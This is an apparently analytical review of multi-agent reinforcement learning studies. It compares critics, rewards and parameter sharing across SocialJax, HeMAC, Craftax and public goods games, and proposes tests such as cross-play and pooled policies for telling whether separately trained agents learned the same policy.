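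The Coop Mining scores are the hardest to interpret because they don't match the returns. A gold ore pays the group at least 16, so the individual-reward agents' gold score of 298 would be worth at least 4,768 if it were a count of whole ores. Those agents earned 446, or 2,676 for the group if that figure is an average per agent. The score must therefore be a count of something else, perhaps each miner's share. That still wouldn't explain why the reward-exchange agents had a lower gold score, 204, but earned about 65% more. Extra iron probably doesn't explain it either, because selfish miners had at least as much reason to collect iron. The scores and the returns may come from different runs, and MAPPO's 10% lead on gold is weak evidence until the mismatch is resolved.

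### Different training settings for PPO and MAPPO

The two methods also trained under very different settings. Guo and colleagues' SocialJax, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, lists the same settings for Clean Up as its preprint.

| Setting in Clean Up | PPO with a local critic | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the game | 256 | 4 |
| Steps between updates | 1,000 | 100 |
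| Environment steps per update | 256,000 | 400 |
| Updates in 300 million steps | about 1,170 | 750,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 2 | 2 |
| Minibatches per pass | 500 | 4 |
| Weight changes in total | about 1.2 million | 6 million |
| Records per minibatch, all seven agents | 3,584 | 700 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Each PPO update used 640 times as much data as a MAPPO update. MAPPO made five times as many changes to its weights, each from a fifth of the records and with twice the learning rate. It is hard to predict which method these differences favour, because frequent updates can speed up early learning but small batches make each update noisier.

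The settings could also explain MAPPO's unstable training. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so copies of the game that start together stay at the same point in the episode. Each PPO update covers 256 whole episodes, while each MAPPO update covers the same tenth of an episode in four copies. In Clean Up, one of those tenths contains the first 50 steps, when the river is always clean, and another contains the end, when it may be badly polluted. A network that updates after each tenth may keep adjusting to the latest one. Training MAPPO with 256 copies, or PPO with four, would show whether the critic or the batches cause the instability.

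The MAPPO settings also turn on an option that scales the clipping limit. If this option divides the limit by the number of agents, as it does in JaxMARL, the limit falls from 0.2 to about 0.03 in a game with seven agents. Sun and colleagues' theory supports narrowing the limit in this way, but the PPO settings list no such option.

The PPO settings turn on automated tuning, while the MAPPO settings list no such option. The learning rate and batch size could both have come from separate searches, which would be legitimate if the searches were equally thorough. The PPO settings also list one seed, although Guo and colleagues attribute the standard deviations of the returns to variation across seeds.

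### Shared and separate networks in SocialJax

SocialJax has a cleaner comparison of shared and separate weights, because a single setting in the PPO code switches between them. The two versions had essentially identical learning curves, and the shared version reached a billion steps only slightly faster.

In Clean Up, the separate networks matched the shared network even though each learned from only a seventh as many records. This suggests that having fewer records did not hold them back. With 256 copies of the game, both kinds of network had plenty of data. The result may not hold with only a few copies, where the shared network's extra data would matter more.

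Guo and colleagues also write that training separate networks is slower but "preserves agent-specific policies that prevent convergence to uniform conventions". Their tests do not measure whether the agents' policies differ. The return and the cooperation measures are totals or averages for the group, so the same 110 cleaned tiles could come from seven agents cleaning about 16 each or from two cleaning 55 each. Learning curves can't show the difference either, especially under the individual reward in Clean Up, where the agents earned nothing and all policies that earn nothing have the same curve.

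Separate weights allow the agents to behave differently, but nothing in independent PPO encourages them to, and the reward may lead them all to the same behaviour. To test the claim, Guo and colleagues could have computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the agents' action probabilities in the same situations, or measured how much each agent cleaned.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also uses separate networks for every agent in SocialJax's Clean Up, to simulate a wider range of strategies. It mainly compares two goals for the group, total welfare and proportional fairness, which MAPPO agents pursued in a fully cooperative version of the game. Training used ten copies of the game, with an initial learning rate of 0.001 for the PPO-type methods. Studies of the same game can therefore differ widely in how much data goes into each update.

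SocialJax comes closest to showing different behaviours side by side in its Schelling diagrams, which plot an agent's average reward against the number of cooperators among its co-players. Guo and colleagues used agents trained with a common reward as cooperators and agents trained with individual rewards as defectors, and ran mixed groups for 30 episodes. In Coop Mining, a defector did well among cooperators because they tended to neglect the iron, which it could collect undisturbed. In Harvest: Open, a single defector severely reduced the other agents' returns by taking the last apple in each patch. The differences between agents come from the reward they trained on, so the diagrams provide little evidence about the effects of shared weights.

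### HeMAC: agents of different types

In SocialJax, all the agents have the same abilities. *The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge* (Dansereau, Lopez Yepez and colleagues, 2025) introduced HeMAC, an environment where abilities differ by design. Quadcopters catch moving targets, and fast, high-flying Observers spot targets and tell the Quadcopters where they are. In the hardest setting, ground vehicles called Provisioners recharge the Quadcopters and carry the targets back.

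HeMAC has three levels:

| Level | What it adds | Smallest team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Fleet | One target at a time | 1 Quadcopter, 1 Observer |
| Fleet | Several targets, buildings, limited batteries and limited communication | 3 Quadcopters, 1 Observer |
| Complex Fleet | Provisioners on a road network, and a limit of one carried target per Quadcopter | 3 Quadcopters, 1 Observer, 2 Provisioners |

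The team receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target and, in Complex Fleet, 25 for retrieving one. Agents are also penalised individually. A Quadcopter that hits an obstacle, for example, loses 20. Dansereau and colleagues trained IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX for a million steps each. QMIX learns a joint value for the team. They ran each algorithm ten times and compared the results with a set of simple hand-written rules.

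In Simple Fleet, IPPO and MAPPO both clearly beat the rules. In the harder levels, neither was much better than the rules, and in Complex Fleet MAPPO did worse than both IPPO and the rules. Dansereau and colleagues conclude that MAPPO's performance declines as agents become less alike and that IPPO overtakes it in highly diverse teams.

The ten runs make this one of the better-replicated results on the question, though the paper gives the returns only as curves. The levels differ in much more than how alike the agents are, since the smallest teams grow from two agents to four and then six, and later levels add obstacles, batteries and a road network. Each addition gives a centralised critic more information to process, even if the agents are no more different. Varying only the agent types, with the map and the number of agents fixed, would isolate the effect of agent differences.

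The critic's input may also have contributed. Dansereau and colleagues describe HeMAC's global state as containing positions, agent types, recent actions and map features, but do not mention the battery levels and loads that agents observe about themselves. If MAPPO's critic received only this state, it could not distinguish a Quadcopter about to run out of power from one with a full battery, whereas IPPO's local critic could. Adding each agent's own observation to the state, as Yu and colleagues recommend, would test this.

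The discount factor probably held back all the learners in the harder levels. Dansereau and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward 30 steps away counts for only 4% of its value. The reward of 25 for retrieving a target after 30 steps of travel is worth about 1 to the agent at the start, while the penalty of 20 for hitting a building applies at once. This may explain why hand-written rules, which do not discount rewards, were hard to beat.

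Dansereau and colleagues also compared IPPO with and without parameter sharing, and sharing did not improve the returns. They attribute this to the need for different strategies within the same policy. But only agents of the same type shared a network in their experiment, so Quadcopters and Observers had separate networks even with sharing. The result is therefore better evidence about whether agents of the same type, such as two Quadcopters, need different weights than about whether agents of different types do.

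### A large gap that may not come from sharing

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found that parameter sharing had a much larger effect in the same environment. They trained two drones and two observers with independent PPO, which gives each agent its own network, and with shared-parameter PPO, which uses one network for both drones and another for both observers. They also trained agents with Rotation Policy Training, in which each agent practises with partners that use different learning algorithms.

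After training, every method was tested in two ways. In one, the agents played with the partners they had trained with. In the other, an agent trained separately with a different algorithm replaced one of them, chosen at random.

| Method | Familiar partners | With an unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-parameter PPO | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
| Independent PPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
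| Rotation Policy Training | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

The figures are mean rewards with standard deviations, and the standard deviation for independent PPO is larger than its mean. LeRoy and Kolb attribute the very large spreads to the environment, where targets and agents start in random places and targets move unpredictably. The standard deviations describe the spread of individual results, so they can't show how much the mean would change if someone retrained the agents.

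The shared agents' reward stayed below zero throughout training, so they hardly learned the game. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that shared-parameter PPO struggled with several types of agent. As in the HeMAC paper, this explanation does not fit the design well, because each type had its own network. The two drones also start in different places and see different things, so one network could still send them to different targets.

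The shared agents scored slightly higher with the unfamiliar partner than with their own, which is the opposite of what would happen if, as LeRoy and Kolb also suspect, they had developed habits that work only with identical partners. They appear to have failed at the game itself. A fault in the shared version's settings, such as an unsuitable learning rate, could explain this, especially since Dansereau and colleagues saw no similar collapse when agents of one type shared weights. The two studies used different software and training lengths, so a direct check would need to run both versions in the same code, with a search over settings for each.

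LeRoy and Kolb infer from overlapping standard deviations that the difference between independent PPO and Rotation Policy Training is not statistically significant. This doesn't follow, because with enough episodes the difference between two averages can be significant even when single episodes vary widely.

### Multi-agent Craftax: trading without a higher return

Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) report a larger test with many resources in *Multi-Agent Craftax*. Craftax is a survival game in which an agent explores generated worlds, gathers food, water, wood, stone and ores, makes tools and fights enemies. The researchers built two multi-agent versions. In one, Craftax-MA, all agents have the same abilities.

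Craftax-Coop has three agents with fixed roles. Only the Miner can make pickaxes, and the others depend on the Miner for stone and ore. Only the Forager can hunt for food and draw water, and the others die of hunger and thirst unless it shares both. The Warrior fights with double strength, and only it can make better swords, using stone or diamonds it must request from the Miner. Agents can trade at any distance. Each agent observes its own role, so a single shared network has the input it needs to behave differently for each role.

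Al Omari and colleagues trained IPPO, MAPPO and PQN, a Q-learning method, for a billion steps with three seeds. All agents received the same reward for each new achievement.

IPPO, MAPPO and PQN reached similar final returns. MAPPO learned fastest at the start but finished with the lowest return. But its agents traded the most, followed by IPPO's and then PQN's. The Warrior's stone sword, which depends on a trade with the Miner, appeared mainly in MAPPO's teams, less in IPPO's and not at all in PQN's.

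The MAPPO team thus traded the most but had the lowest return. One reason may be that trading takes time away from achievements an agent can reach alone. The comparison needed both measures, because return alone would not have shown the trading and MAPPO would have ranked clearly first by trades alone.

Al Omari and colleagues took the settings for IPPO and MAPPO from earlier single-agent work, but gave MAPPO fewer copies of the game because of memory limits, so the comparison was not fully equal. An agent's observation in Craftax-Coop has 8,728 numbers, so a critic that joins three agents' observations would receive 26,184. Because independent learning wins in some cases, they conclude that common multi-agent versions of PPO are overfitted to a few popular environments. The Craftax-Coop results do not support so strong a conclusion, because there were only three seeds, the final returns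 were similar and the numbers of copies were unequal.

The Craftax-MA results on rewards are a counterexample to those from SocialJax. Al Omari and colleagues trained only MAPPO, with teams of different sizes, and increased the number of animals and enemies with team size. No team earned more than 15% of the maximum. Under a common reward, the return per agent fell as teams grew. The fall was smaller with individual rewards, and the researchers attribute this difference to the difficulty of telling which agent had earned a common reward. Competition for resources also contributed to the fall, since larger teams collected less food, drink and stone per agent.

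In SocialJax, a common reward helped most in games where work such as cleaning benefits others but earns no reward for the agent doing it. In Craftax-MA, agents benefit from their own gathering and crafting, so a common reward has fewer incentive problems to correct and still adds noise.

In Craftax-Coop, adding a reward for keeping up food and water noticeably improved MAPPO's performance. The benefits of eating and drinking arrive many steps later, and the critic estimated them poorly without the extra reward. As in Clean Up, changing the reward made more difference than the choice of critic.

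### Where cooperation begins in a public goods game

*MAPPO-LCR* (2025) shows the separate effects of critic and reward most clearly, in a game with a known threshold. In a spatial public goods game, agents on a grid decide whether to contribute to a pool they share with their neighbours. The contributions are multiplied by a factor $r$ and divided equally among the group, including those who gave nothing. In a group of $G$ agents, a contribution of 1 returns $r/G$ to the contributor, so in the usual groups of five the contributor gains from it only when $r$ exceeds 5.

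*MAPPO-LCR* compares PPO, MAPPO and a version of MAPPO with an added reward for local cooperation, with 50 runs of each method at every value of $r$. Under both PPO and MAPPO, agents began to cooperate at about $r = 5$. MAPPO's results varied less between runs than PPO's, but still varied a lot at $r = 5$. With the added reward, cooperation began at $r = 4.4$, and the results were almost identical across runs.

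The centralised critic therefore made the outcome more consistent but did not move the threshold, whereas the new reward did. The paper compares MAPPO with "independently learned PPO policies", so the two may also have differed in weight sharing, and that difference could account for part of the gain in consistency.

*A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports a more favourable result for MAPPO in a board game that mixes cooperation and competition. MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept a higher return over the long run. Here too, the difference may reflect both the critic and weight sharing, so it can't be credited to the critic alone.

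### Who compared what

None of SocialJax, HeMAC, and LeRoy and Kolb's study measured how differently the agents act. The closest substitutes are counts of cooperation across the whole group or, in Craftax, counts of trades.

| Comparison | What differed between the arms | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialJax, shared v. separate PPO | Weight sharing | Almost identical learning curves | Return and training time, no diversity |
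| SocialJax, PPO with individual v. common reward | Reward | Common reward better in all nine games | Return and group cooperation, no diversity |
| SocialJax, PPO with common reward v. MAPPO | Critic, batch size, number of updates, learning rate | MAPPO more cooperative in five games, less in four | Return and group cooperation, no diversity |
| HeMAC, IPPO v. MAPPO | Critic | Both good in the simplest level, MAPPO behind in the hardest | Return, no diversity |
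| HeMAC, IPPO with and without sharing | Weight sharing within each type | Sharing did not help | Return, no diversity |
| LeRoy and Kolb | Weight sharing within each type | Separate networks far ahead, with very large spreads | Return, also with an unfamiliar partner, no diversity |
| Multi-agent Craftax, IPPO v. MAPPO | Critic, number of copies | Similar returns, MAPPO lowest but with most trades | Return, trades and achievements |
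| *MAPPO-LCR*, PPO v. MAPPO | Critic, possibly weight sharing | Same threshold for cooperation, smaller spread with MAPPO | Share of cooperators |
| *A Gamified Framework*, independent learners v. MAPPO | Critic, possibly weight sharing | MAPPO faster and higher | Return and speed of learning |

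## Testing whether separately trained agents have learned the same policy

Shared and separate networks had nearly identical learning curves in SocialJax, but nobody measured whether the separate networks had learned different policies. The question is both whether teammates from the same run act alike and whether agents from runs that differ only in their random seed act alike.

Comparing the networks' weights can't settle whether separately trained agents have learned the same policy. As Bettini and colleagues point out, networks with different weights can behave the same way. Reordering a network's hidden units, for example, changes its list of weights but not its outputs. The tests therefore have to compare what the agents do.

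### Why separate networks may end up alike

Separate agents often face the same learning problem. If they receive the same kind of observation, earn reward by the same rules and use the same algorithm, they will all tend to learn the same strategy when the task has only one good one.

Bettini and colleagues tested whether separately trained agents learn the same policy, using four agents that had separate networks and earned individual rewards for getting closer to a goal. Every agent observed the positions of all the goals, so it could learn which one was its own only from its reward. The researchers varied the number of different goals from four down to one and ran five seeds for each. Agents with a common goal learned nearly the same policy. System Neural Diversity (SND) fell as the agents shared more goals, and approached 0 when all four had the same one. In a related experiment where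 every agent had its own goal, SND was 1.51 for two agents and 1.43 for eight. This is a favourable case for convergence, since each agent's reward was frequent and depended only on its own movement.

Agents can also converge on a poor strategy. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents with independent PPO on a small grid with one stag and two plants. Each agent earns 25 if they catch the stag together and 2 for a plant, but an agent that meets the stag alone loses 1. They did five training runs on each of eight versions of the game, which differed in how much was random. In three versions, all with a randomly moving stag, the pair's combined reward rarely exceeded 4, the amount two foragers earn. Yasir and colleagues conclude that both agents had learned to forage.

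Agents may not converge even when they are rewarded for acting alike. In Tessera and colleagues' Synchronisation Game, 16 separate networks scored no better than random choice.

### What drives them apart

Small random differences can grow because each agent adapts to the others. Take again the game in which two agents earn 1 only if they pick different actions, with $p$ and $q$ as their probabilities of picking action 0. The slope of the expected reward is $1-2q$ with respect to $p$ and $1-2p$ with respect to $q$. If gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ acts directly on the probabilities, each update gives

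$$p - q \;\to\; (1+2\eta)(p-q), \qquad p + q - 1 \;\to\; (1-2\eta)(p+q-1).$$

The difference between the agents grows and their average moves towards 1/2. With $\eta = 0.1$, an initial difference of 0.01 grows into complete specialisation in about 26 updates. The agent that starts with the higher probability ends up always picking action 0, so a different seed can reverse the roles.

In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove that separate policies can learn an optimal solution to this game, and note that which one they reach can depend heavily on their initialisation. They also tested a version with four agents and four actions, where the team earns 1 only if every agent picks a different action. Of the 256 combinations of actions, 24 earn the reward. Within a run, separate policies always settled on just one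 of these, although different runs may find different ones.

The same happened in Bridge, a game in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one has to wait. Separate networks reached the optimal reward of −0.48, while a shared network without agent IDs reached −0.64. With separate networks, the same agent always crossed first. The policy's entropy when both agents stood at the ends of the bridge was 0.01, where 0 means the same choice every time. Fu and colleagues raised it to 0.74 with an auto-regressive policy, in which each agent receives the actions of the agents before it. That policy learned both crossing orders, but it requires agents to communicate their actions during play.

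In resource games, scarce roles have a similar effect. Once a few Clean Up agents keep the river clean, another cleaner adds few apples, so an agent that is slower to learn cleaning does better by harvesting. With individual rewards, free-riding makes the agents' policies differ even more. Free-riding can also make the policies alike again if the cleaners stop cleaning too, which probably explains why SocialJax's independent learners collected almost no apples.

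Agents with different goals also behave differently. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) gave groups of four agents built-in preferences about how to divide reward between themselves and others. Groups with varied preferences behaved significantly more diversely than groups with no built-in preferences, but groups whose members all had the same preference did not. The pattern of contact between agents may also matter. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), a review of learning models in biology, reports that social networks can favour variety when local connections dominate.

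### Why equal returns leave the question open

Many sets of policies can earn the same return. In the four-agent game, all 24 successful combinations earn 1, so two runs can have the same final return even if no agent takes the same action in both. Bettini and colleagues' navigation teams all reached the same reward, whether their agents were nearly identical or all different.

An average return can also come from a mixture of outcomes. In the stag game, a pair earns 1 when one agent forages and the other meets the stag alone. A pair that caught the stag in 6% of episodes and earned 1 in the rest would average 4, the same as a pair that always forages. Yasir and colleagues' explanation is much more likely, but counting the stags caught and plants foraged would confirm it.

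Teams that earn equal returns in training can also differ in how well they handle noise later. In another of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, two identical robots carried an off-centre load through a gap. Teams with shared and separate networks both reached the maximum reward, but the separate networks had learned clearly different policies. When the researchers added random noise to the trained robots' observations, the team with separate networks lost less reward.

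### Four tests

Each test below changes or compares the trained policies without training them further. The last column shows each test applied to separate networks that have solved the four-agent game, where each agent always picks a different action from the others.

| Test | If the policies are the same | If the policies differ | Four-agent game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare action probabilities in the same states | Distance near 0 | Distance clearly above 0 | JSD of 2 bits, the maximum |
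| Swap two agents' networks | Nothing changes | Jobs move with the networks, and the group's return may change | Return stays at 1 |
| Give all agents one pooled policy | Return and behaviour stay the same | Return falls if the differences mattered | Return falls to 0.09 |
| Pair agents from different runs | Return matches that of the original teams | Return falls if the runs learned incompatible habits | Return falls to 0.25 on average |

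The most direct test is to compare the agents' action probabilities using the distance measures described earlier. Trained networks never match exactly, so the distance between teammates should be compared with a baseline, such as the distance between one agent's policies at two late points in training. If teammates are no further apart than that, it is reasonable to treat them as having the same policy.

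Averaging the distance between policies over states can hide a disagreement that determines how the game goes. In one Overcooked kitchen, Zhang and colleagues found that some agents holding an onion in the bottom left corner preferred to go up and circle the kitchen clockwise, while agents from other runs went right and circled it anticlockwise. Plotting the distance at each common state would show such a split.

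One test is to swap two agents' networks at the start of an episode and replay the same starting conditions. If the agents have the same abilities and random starting positions, the swap only relabels them, so the group's expected return can't change, however different the policies are. In Bridge, too, the team should still succeed after a swap, but the other agent would cross first.

Counting what each agent does is therefore a better test. If a cleaner's network keeps cleaning after it takes over a harvester's place, the role belongs to the network, but if it starts harvesting, the role comes from the place. The group's return is more informative when the agents' bodies or starting positions differ. For example, swapping the networks of the two robots of unequal size described earlier would send the larger one towards the smaller gap.

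One test is to pool the policies by training a single policy, without agent IDs, to imitate the whole team's recorded actions, and then having every agent use it. In the four-agent game, the pooled policy would pick each action a quarter of the time and succeed in 24 of 256 cases, or 9%.

A lower return could also mean that the imitation was poor. To check for this, the experimenter can imitate each agent separately by the same procedure and compare the pooled team with the team of separate imitations. An unchanged return shows that any differences between the agents are unnecessary for the team's return.

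**Pairing agents from different runs.** Researchers call this cross-play. *ConventionPlay* (2026) arranges the results in a matrix,

$$X_{ij} = J(\pi_i, \pi_j),$$

where $J$ is the joint return of policies $i$ and $j$. The diagonal holds each policy's return with itself, and the other entries show how it does with strangers. In larger teams the experimenter has to choose how many agents to replace. McKee and colleagues placed one agent from one population with five from another in a six-player game.

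Cross-play measures whether policies are compatible, which is a weaker condition than being the same. *ConventionPlay* defines compatibility by return alone and allows for adaptive policies that follow different conventions with different partners. Two such policies could score well together and still act differently in many states.

Results vary between tasks. Zhang and colleagues used a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only by standing on the same one of two goals. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves on many maps coped with new goal positions but earned less with a partner from another seed. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five seeds did about as well with partners from other seeds as with partners from their own run. The paper attributes this to its method, which starts every run from a policy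 that imitates human driving and penalises large departures from it.

Pairing agents trained with different seeds of one implementation also seems to be enough to test whether they can work with agents from other implementations of the same method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) trained 176 policies with 22 implementations and found no gap between pairs from the same implementation and pairs from different ones. It warns that a few bad seeds can distort the average, since each takes part in many pairings. Reporting the result of every pairing makes such seeds visible.

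### What researchers have measured in resource games

Few researchers have compared separately trained policies in resource games, and the results from 2025 and 2026 do not cover independent PPO in games like Coop Mining or Clean Up. In the study with the most similar task, McKee and colleagues (2021) used HarvestPatch, a six-player relative of SocialJax's Harvest games. They trained populations of one, two, four or eight networks with V-MPO, an algorithm that, like PPO, learns from fresh experience. They drew each game's six players from the population, so with a population of one, a single network controlled all six.

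One study of a resource game measured diversity as the probability that two agents from the population choose different actions in the same state. With five runs per setting, diversity rose with population size, while the agents' rewards did not change significantly. The researchers suggest random starting weights and independent exploration as likely causes. Part of the rise is built into the measure, because a population of one has no second policy to compare. The result still shows that agents can earn similar rewards with different policies.

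Ray's experiments with Dispersion also used food-collecting agents, but a controller held the team's diversity at a chosen value, so the experiments can't show how different the agents would have become without the controller.

#### One rule for 448 agents

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, used the pooled-policy test on a much larger group of 448 cooperators and 192 defectors, which live on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produce a resource that everyone consumes, defectors only consume it, and crowding harms every agent. Agents can't change type and learn only whether to stay, move left or move right.

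Each agent had a private table with a value for each of three actions in 729 situations, and updated it by Q-learning from its own payoff, without PPO or neural networks. All the tables started with equal values for the three actions, so any differences between them came from the agents' experience and not from random starting weights.

When only the cooperators learned, they gathered around patches rich in the resource. Zhang and Zhao then pooled the cooperators' recorded actions into one rule with six situations, defined only by how rich an agent's own patch is and whether exactly one neighbouring patch is richer. They had all cooperators follow this rule in five new episodes for each of ten training seeds. Clustering is the variance in the number of cooperators per patch divided by its mean, which is about 1 for random placement.

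| Who learned | Clustering under the learned tables | Clustering under the pooled rule | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators only | 24.6 | 27.3 | +1.4 to +3.9 |
| Both types, at equal rates | 7.4 | 5.5 | −3.1 to −0.7 |

When both types learned, defectors followed their own pooled rule. The pooled rules produced clusters in both cases, and these disappeared when the researchers removed the cooperators' preference for richer neighbours. There was somewhat more clustering than in the original in one case and somewhat less in the other.

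This is good evidence that the clusters don't depend on differences between individual cooperators, but much weaker evidence that the cooperators had the same policy. Zhang and Zhao say that the pooled rule is a smaller model and not equivalent to the tables. Clustering is also easy to produce, since three hand-written rules for seeking out the resource scored between 39.9 and 51.3. The pooled rule discards both the differences between agents and most of what each agent observed, and either loss could explain the remaining gap. Giving each agent its own six-situation rule would separate the two explanations.

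The result also depends on which behaviour the rule has to reproduce. When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, the clusters became bands that travelled around the ring. The pooled rule doesn't distinguish left from right, so it can't produce travel in a preferred direction. A larger rule with 27 situations, which does distinguish them, reproduced the travel in 49 of the 50 runs that had shown it. In those runs, on average 96% of cooperators and 86% of defectors favoured the direction of the band. The environment has no preferred direction, and bands from different seeds travelled in opposite directions, so agents in one run had learned a common convention that agents in another run might not share.

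Zhang and Zhao also took defectors that had learned alongside cooperators and placed them with cooperators from other runs, in which the defectors had moved at random. The cooperators' clustering rose from 24.7 to 45.6, and the group's total payoff fell from 1,759 to 883. With the cooperators they had trained alongside, the same defectors reduced clustering from 11.0 to 7.9. The effect of the defectors' policy thus depended on which defectors the cooperators had learned with.

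The results of these tests can also change as training continues. In one condition that Zhang and Zhao extended from 200 to 1,600 episodes, the preferred direction reversed once in each of the five seeds. Policies from two points in the same run can therefore follow opposite conventions, so repeating the tests at several checkpoints is worthwhile.

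## Choosing between one network, separate networks and partial sharing

A designer has to decide how many networks to train before there are any trained policies to test. Four questions usually settle the choice: whether the group gets a higher return when its agents act differently, whether the agents can tell their situations apart, how many agents there are, and how much data the designer can collect. If acting differently doesn't raise the return, one shared network is the natural choice and the other three questions hardly matter.

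### The four questions in order

When the reward breaks down into efforts and task scores, the heterogeneity gain of Amir and colleagues can answer the first question. Otherwise, a pilot comparing one shared network with a set of separate networks gives a rough answer. In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) found that full sharing beat separate networks in foraging and StarCraft battles, where they expected agents to do well by acting alike. Separate networks did better on simulated robots whose limbs are controlled by different agents.

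If agents benefit from behaving differently, the next thing to check is whether an agent's observation shows which job it should do. If so, a shared network without IDs may be enough. Otherwise, adding agent IDs is the simplest remedy, though an unreliable one. In StarCraft, *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that IDs helped teams of five and eight Marines. They did not help a team of 27 or a team of mixed units, and training became slower.

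The evidence is against making the shared network wider. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a colour that it could not see and rewarded it for reaching the landmark of that colour. A shared network with agent IDs did badly with only three colours, even when its parameter count grew in proportion to the number of colours. They suspected that the agents' updates interfered with each other.

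*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in tasks whose phases call for different behaviour. A single policy fell further behind as the number of phases grew, and extra parameters didn't help and sometimes hurt. However, the paper concludes that destructive interference was not the main cause, because the cosine similarity of the gradients stayed close to the $1/\sqrt{M}$ expected of unrelated gradients from $M$ phases, falling from 0.675 to 0.195 as the phases increased from 2 to 20. The paper studies phases of a task, so its results apply to teams of agents only by analogy.

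Training separate networks takes more computation as the number of agents grows. With 30 agents, Christianos and colleagues needed almost twice as long to train separate networks as to train one network per group of similar agents. With 200 agents, separate networks needed too much computation to run at all. The number of distinct jobs is often much smaller than the number of agents, so 200 agents with four jobs may need only four networks.

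Useful data is scarcest when rewards are rare. Christianos and colleagues trained 16 warehouse robots of two kinds, each rewarded only for delivering shelves of its own colour. The group return was 0.33 with separate networks, 21.3 with one shared network that was given agent IDs, and 32.3 with one network per kind. The researchers suggest that sharing also combined the few rewards the robots found, which gave learning a useful direction.

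| Choice | What speaks for it | Sign that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no ID | Acting alike is best, or observations show each agent its job | Agents with similar views crowd onto the same resource |
| One network with ID | A few agents need fixed jobs that observations don't reveal | Changing the ID while keeping the observation hardly changes the action |
| Separate networks | There are few agents, simulation is cheap and lasting roles pay | Returns are still rising when the budget runs out, or all the agents have learned the same policy |
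| Partial sharing | There are many agents but few jobs, or data is limited and roles still pay | Agents in one group need different jobs, or the return depends heavily on the method's extra settings |

### A score meant to make the choice

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, tried to replace such judgements with a measure of role diversity. They averaged each agent's action probabilities over a window of time steps, then calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each pair of agents' averages in both directions and added the two values. Role diversity is the mean of these sums over all pairs. They then trained teams with VDN, using eight seeds and three degrees of sharing. The table shows the reward each version gained after the learning curves began to separate.

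| Task | Role diversity | Separate | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSpread | 14.1 | 142.9 | 176.4 | 198.0 |
| DoubleSpread-2 | 17.6 | 53.2 | 34.6 | 15.9 |
| Tag | 17.8 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 59.2 |
| Adversary | 18.3 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| StarCraft, 2 Marines | 12.2 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| StarCraft, 4 Marines v. 3 Zealots | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| StarCraft, 4 Marines v. 4 Zealots | 19.3 | 12.7 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
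| StarCraft, 4 different units v. 5 Zealots | 22.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

Hu, Xie and colleagues conclude that teams with high role diversity should not share parameters. Their results support this for the tasks with the highest and lowest role diversity, but not for those in between. DoubleSpread-2 and Tag have almost the same role diversity score, yet separate networks gained more than three times as much as a shared network in DoubleSpread-2 and slightly less in Tag. Partial sharing did best in four of the eight tasks.

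The largest gap was in DoubleSpread-4, where separate networks gained 192.4 and the shared network 5.3. Halfway through training, the figures were 29.5 and 11.4, so a pilot run of that length would have ranked the two correctly but greatly understated the gap.

The score has two weaknesses as a guide to whether agents need separate networks. Hu, Xie and colleagues computed it from separate networks they had already trained, so a designer has to train separate networks to use the score. It also compares overall action frequencies, so agents that follow the same rule in different places can score as diverse.

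### Grouping similar agents

The simplest form of partial sharing gives each group of agents its own network. Christianos and colleagues form the groups before training starts:

1. Let all agents act at random, and record their observations, actions and rewards.
2. Train an encoder that receives only an agent's ID and outputs a short list of numbers, $z$. A decoder receives $z$ with the agent's observation and action, and predicts its reward and next observation.
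3. Cluster the agents by their values of $z$, and train one policy per cluster.

The decoder gets information about an agent's ID only through $z$, so agents end up with similar values of $z$ if the same actions have similar consequences for them. With 30 agents of five colours that also had different types of observation, five networks, one per group, scored −374 and 30 separate networks scored −398, a difference within the variation between seeds. A single shared network with IDs scored −948. Making too few groups lowered the return, but making too many did little harm.

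The method can't find roles that the environment does not impose. Christianos and colleagues say that agents with identical dynamics and rewards may still need different roles, and leave that case to future work.

In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) instead regroup the agents throughout training with MAPPO. At regular intervals, their method learns from recent play to predict what happens to each agent, and measures how differently it represents any two agents in the same situations. It uses this heterogeneity distance to form new groups, then matches each group to an existing network.

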